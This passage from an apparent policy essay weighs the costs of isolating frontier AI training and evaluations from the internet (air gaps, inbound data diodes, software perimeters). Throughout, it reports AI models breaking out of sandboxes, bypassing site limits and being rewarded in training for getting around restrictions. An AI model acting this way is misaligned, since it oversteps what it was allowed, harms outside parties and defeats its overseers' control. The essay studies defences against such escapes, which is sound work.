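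Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access across its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the problems had also appeared in the company's internal use of Claude, so evaluations are only part of the risk. Anthropic plans to move its internal agents to centralised infrastructure with strong isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. The company will keep the restriction on evaluations until it is confident that it can control and track what its agents do.

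None of these accounts reports a similar cut-off for training. Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. This addresses the cause of the behaviour but does not establish which of those environments can reach the internet.

The change may make Anthropic's models harder to compare with those of other laboratories. The Tribune reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and other laboratories may still run the originals on the live web. Any form of isolation would have this effect, whether a firewall or a diode enforced it.

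### The case against full physical isolation

In May 2024, two years before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI objected to air gaps and to the word "airgap" itself. It argued that model weights differ from other valuable secrets because almost all their usefulness depends on being online. A cryptocurrency owner can keep a "cold wallet" off the internet, and a root certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, can isolate its keys permanently. But weights must be on computers that customers can reach if the model is to answer questions, and on research computers if it is to be trained.

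OpenAI preferred what it called flexible network isolation. AI systems could work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks, while administrators kept a carefully designed way to manage them. OpenAI thought this might suit its most sensitive workloads but not internet-facing tools.

This argument is strong for a model that serves customers but much weaker for one in training, which has none. OpenAI was also thinking mainly about thieves trying to get in, and had less reason in 2024 to worry about a model trying to get out. Its October 2026 policy seems consistent with the older position, since the company now includes frontier training among the workloads that should run offline but has not removed the management connections.

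The OpenAI security engineer who complained about calls to unplug the models makes the more practical objection that a perimeter serving thousands of researchers and their changing environments will keep accumulating exceptions. But Lowyat.NET reports that the same engineer considers the sandboxing problem tractable, so the objection is a warning about the amount of work involved.

An inbound diode allows constant editing of code and environments, because the new versions travel inwards. Reviewing them takes time, but a careful developer would review them under any kind of isolation. It is harder for the person who wrote the code to find out why it failed, because the diode blocks information from travelling outwards.

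Steven Adler told Fortune in October that the overhead of moving research teams into data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, would be huge, and he doubted that it would be worthwhile for a company acting alone.

Whether researchers would have to move near the data centre depends on where the security perimeter runs. The SL5 Standard allows a developer to extend it to include a city office, joined to the data centre by a private encrypted line. Researchers could then commute to that office. The developer would have to protect a second building full of people and equipment, and staff could no longer work from home or while travelling. These burdens are real, but considerably smaller than relocating a research department.

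The second half, about acting alone, is harder to answer. The NRC's rule applied to every American plant, so no operator had to fear that its domestic rivals would avoid the expense. A rule for AI training could do the same within one country, but American AI laboratories also compete with Chinese ones, unlike American reactors. OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted some cost by going partly offline, but neither has taken the step Adler was describing.

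### The case for it

After the July breach, Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at a research unit of the security company Sophos, said such a test belonged in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes him and Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations.

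These two diagnoses call for different remedies. If carelessness caused the breach, a more careful company could fix the problem without new hardware. That was plausible in July but became less so in September, when another model got out after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls.

Pilling's advice was about a hacking test conducted without the usual safeguards, and it is easier to follow there than in training. Such a test involves fewer people and fewer code changes, and the team can stay on site until it ends. A developer could try a diode in these tests first to learn how much trouble it causes, but training would still need protection.

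The strongest economic argument for physical isolation is the disruption OpenAI has already faced without it. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It halted riskier runs after the breach and paused RL for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. On 18 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many workloads for its Astra model were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, which suggests that the disruption had affected that work too.

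The September breakout led to another pause of 11 days. Clubic reports that the red-team exercise consumed hundreds of billions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million. OpenAI now requires such an exercise before each frontier training run, so the expense will recur. The company said in November that its safety requirements as a whole slow its releases.

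The two pauses together lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year. If they had stopped all research and a diode would have prevented both, the diode would have saved time that year as long as it slowed research by less than about 7%.

The real break-even point could be higher or lower than that figure. It falls if we account for the research that continued during the pauses and for OpenAI's use of the August pause partly to expand its monitoring, which it would have needed anyway. The weeks that engineers spent rebuilding the research environment raise it, as does any damage to OpenAI's reputation. A calculation of OpenAI's own time leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, though that harm is a large part of the reason for isolating the model.

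### Which costs come from the diode

Most of the expense of working offline also arises with other kinds of isolation, though people tend to discuss it as part of the cost of a diode.

| Cost | Software perimeter | Air gap | Inbound diode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline web copy and package mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screening incoming data and code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power for monitoring the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
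| Researchers inside the perimeter to see results | No | Yes | Yes |
| People on site at night to handle alarms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-carrying weights out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-carrying data in | No | Yes | No, after the initial load |
| One-way hardware and transfer software | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI already bears the first and third of these costs, and presumably some of the second. The next three come from removing the outbound path, so they would be the same with an air gap. Only the cost in the last row is specific to the diode, but with a diode, staff don't have to carry drives in every day.

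As an illustration, suppose a developer buys ten certified diodes at $100,000 each, for a total of $1 million. If its cluster has 100,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour to run, the diodes cost as much as five hours of computing.

Staffing costs more. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five employees, once holidays and illness are included. Four such positions would need 20 people, who would cost $8 million a year at $400,000 each.

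The cost of lost research time could easily exceed both. The same cluster costs about $1.75 billion a year to run. If isolation made the research 5% less productive, the developer would waste nearly $90 million of computing a year and the equivalent of 50 people's work in a team of 1,000. A developer trying to economise should therefore spend generously on saving researchers' time, for example with a comfortable office inside the perimeter and enough reviewers to approve changes quickly, because a cheaper diode would save almost nothing.

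A software perimeter avoids a diode's staffing costs but may become more expensive to defend as models improve, because engineers have to keep attacking and repairing every service that crosses the boundary. A diode leaves fewer such services, though staff would still have to test for stray cables and repair flaws inside the cluster.

### What nobody seems to have measured

The 5% in that calculation is an assumption, and there appears to be no published measurement to replace it. OpenAI mentioned great cost and delays but gave no figure. Its statement covered several things together, including the pauses, the move to new environments and the stronger isolation itself. The pauses and the move are mostly temporary, whereas the isolation would slow research for as long as it stayed in place.

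A laboratory could measure the loss fairly cheaply by running pairs of similar research projects on small, harmless models. It would randomly assign one project in each pair to a team working under the rules of the basic design. That team would read its results only in a designated room and submit every change for review. After a few months, the laboratory could compare how long each team took to get from an idea to a result. It would not need a diode, since the rules cause nearly all the delay.

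Nobody has published a comparison of offline and live web training, so it is unknown how well OpenAI's offline copy works compared with the real web. Stored pages can teach a model to find information, but it is less clear that they can teach it to fill in a form that rejects the first attempt, or to cope with a site that has changed since yesterday, unless engineers build a working imitation of the site. If models trained offline were worse at these tasks, the developer would lose revenue as well as time, because customers pay for agents that can do them.

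A developer could also test this with weak models by training some on the live web and others on the copy, then giving both groups the same unfamiliar sites. The result might not hold for the strongest models, which a developer has most reason to keep offline, because they may learn more from subtle differences between the live web and the copy.
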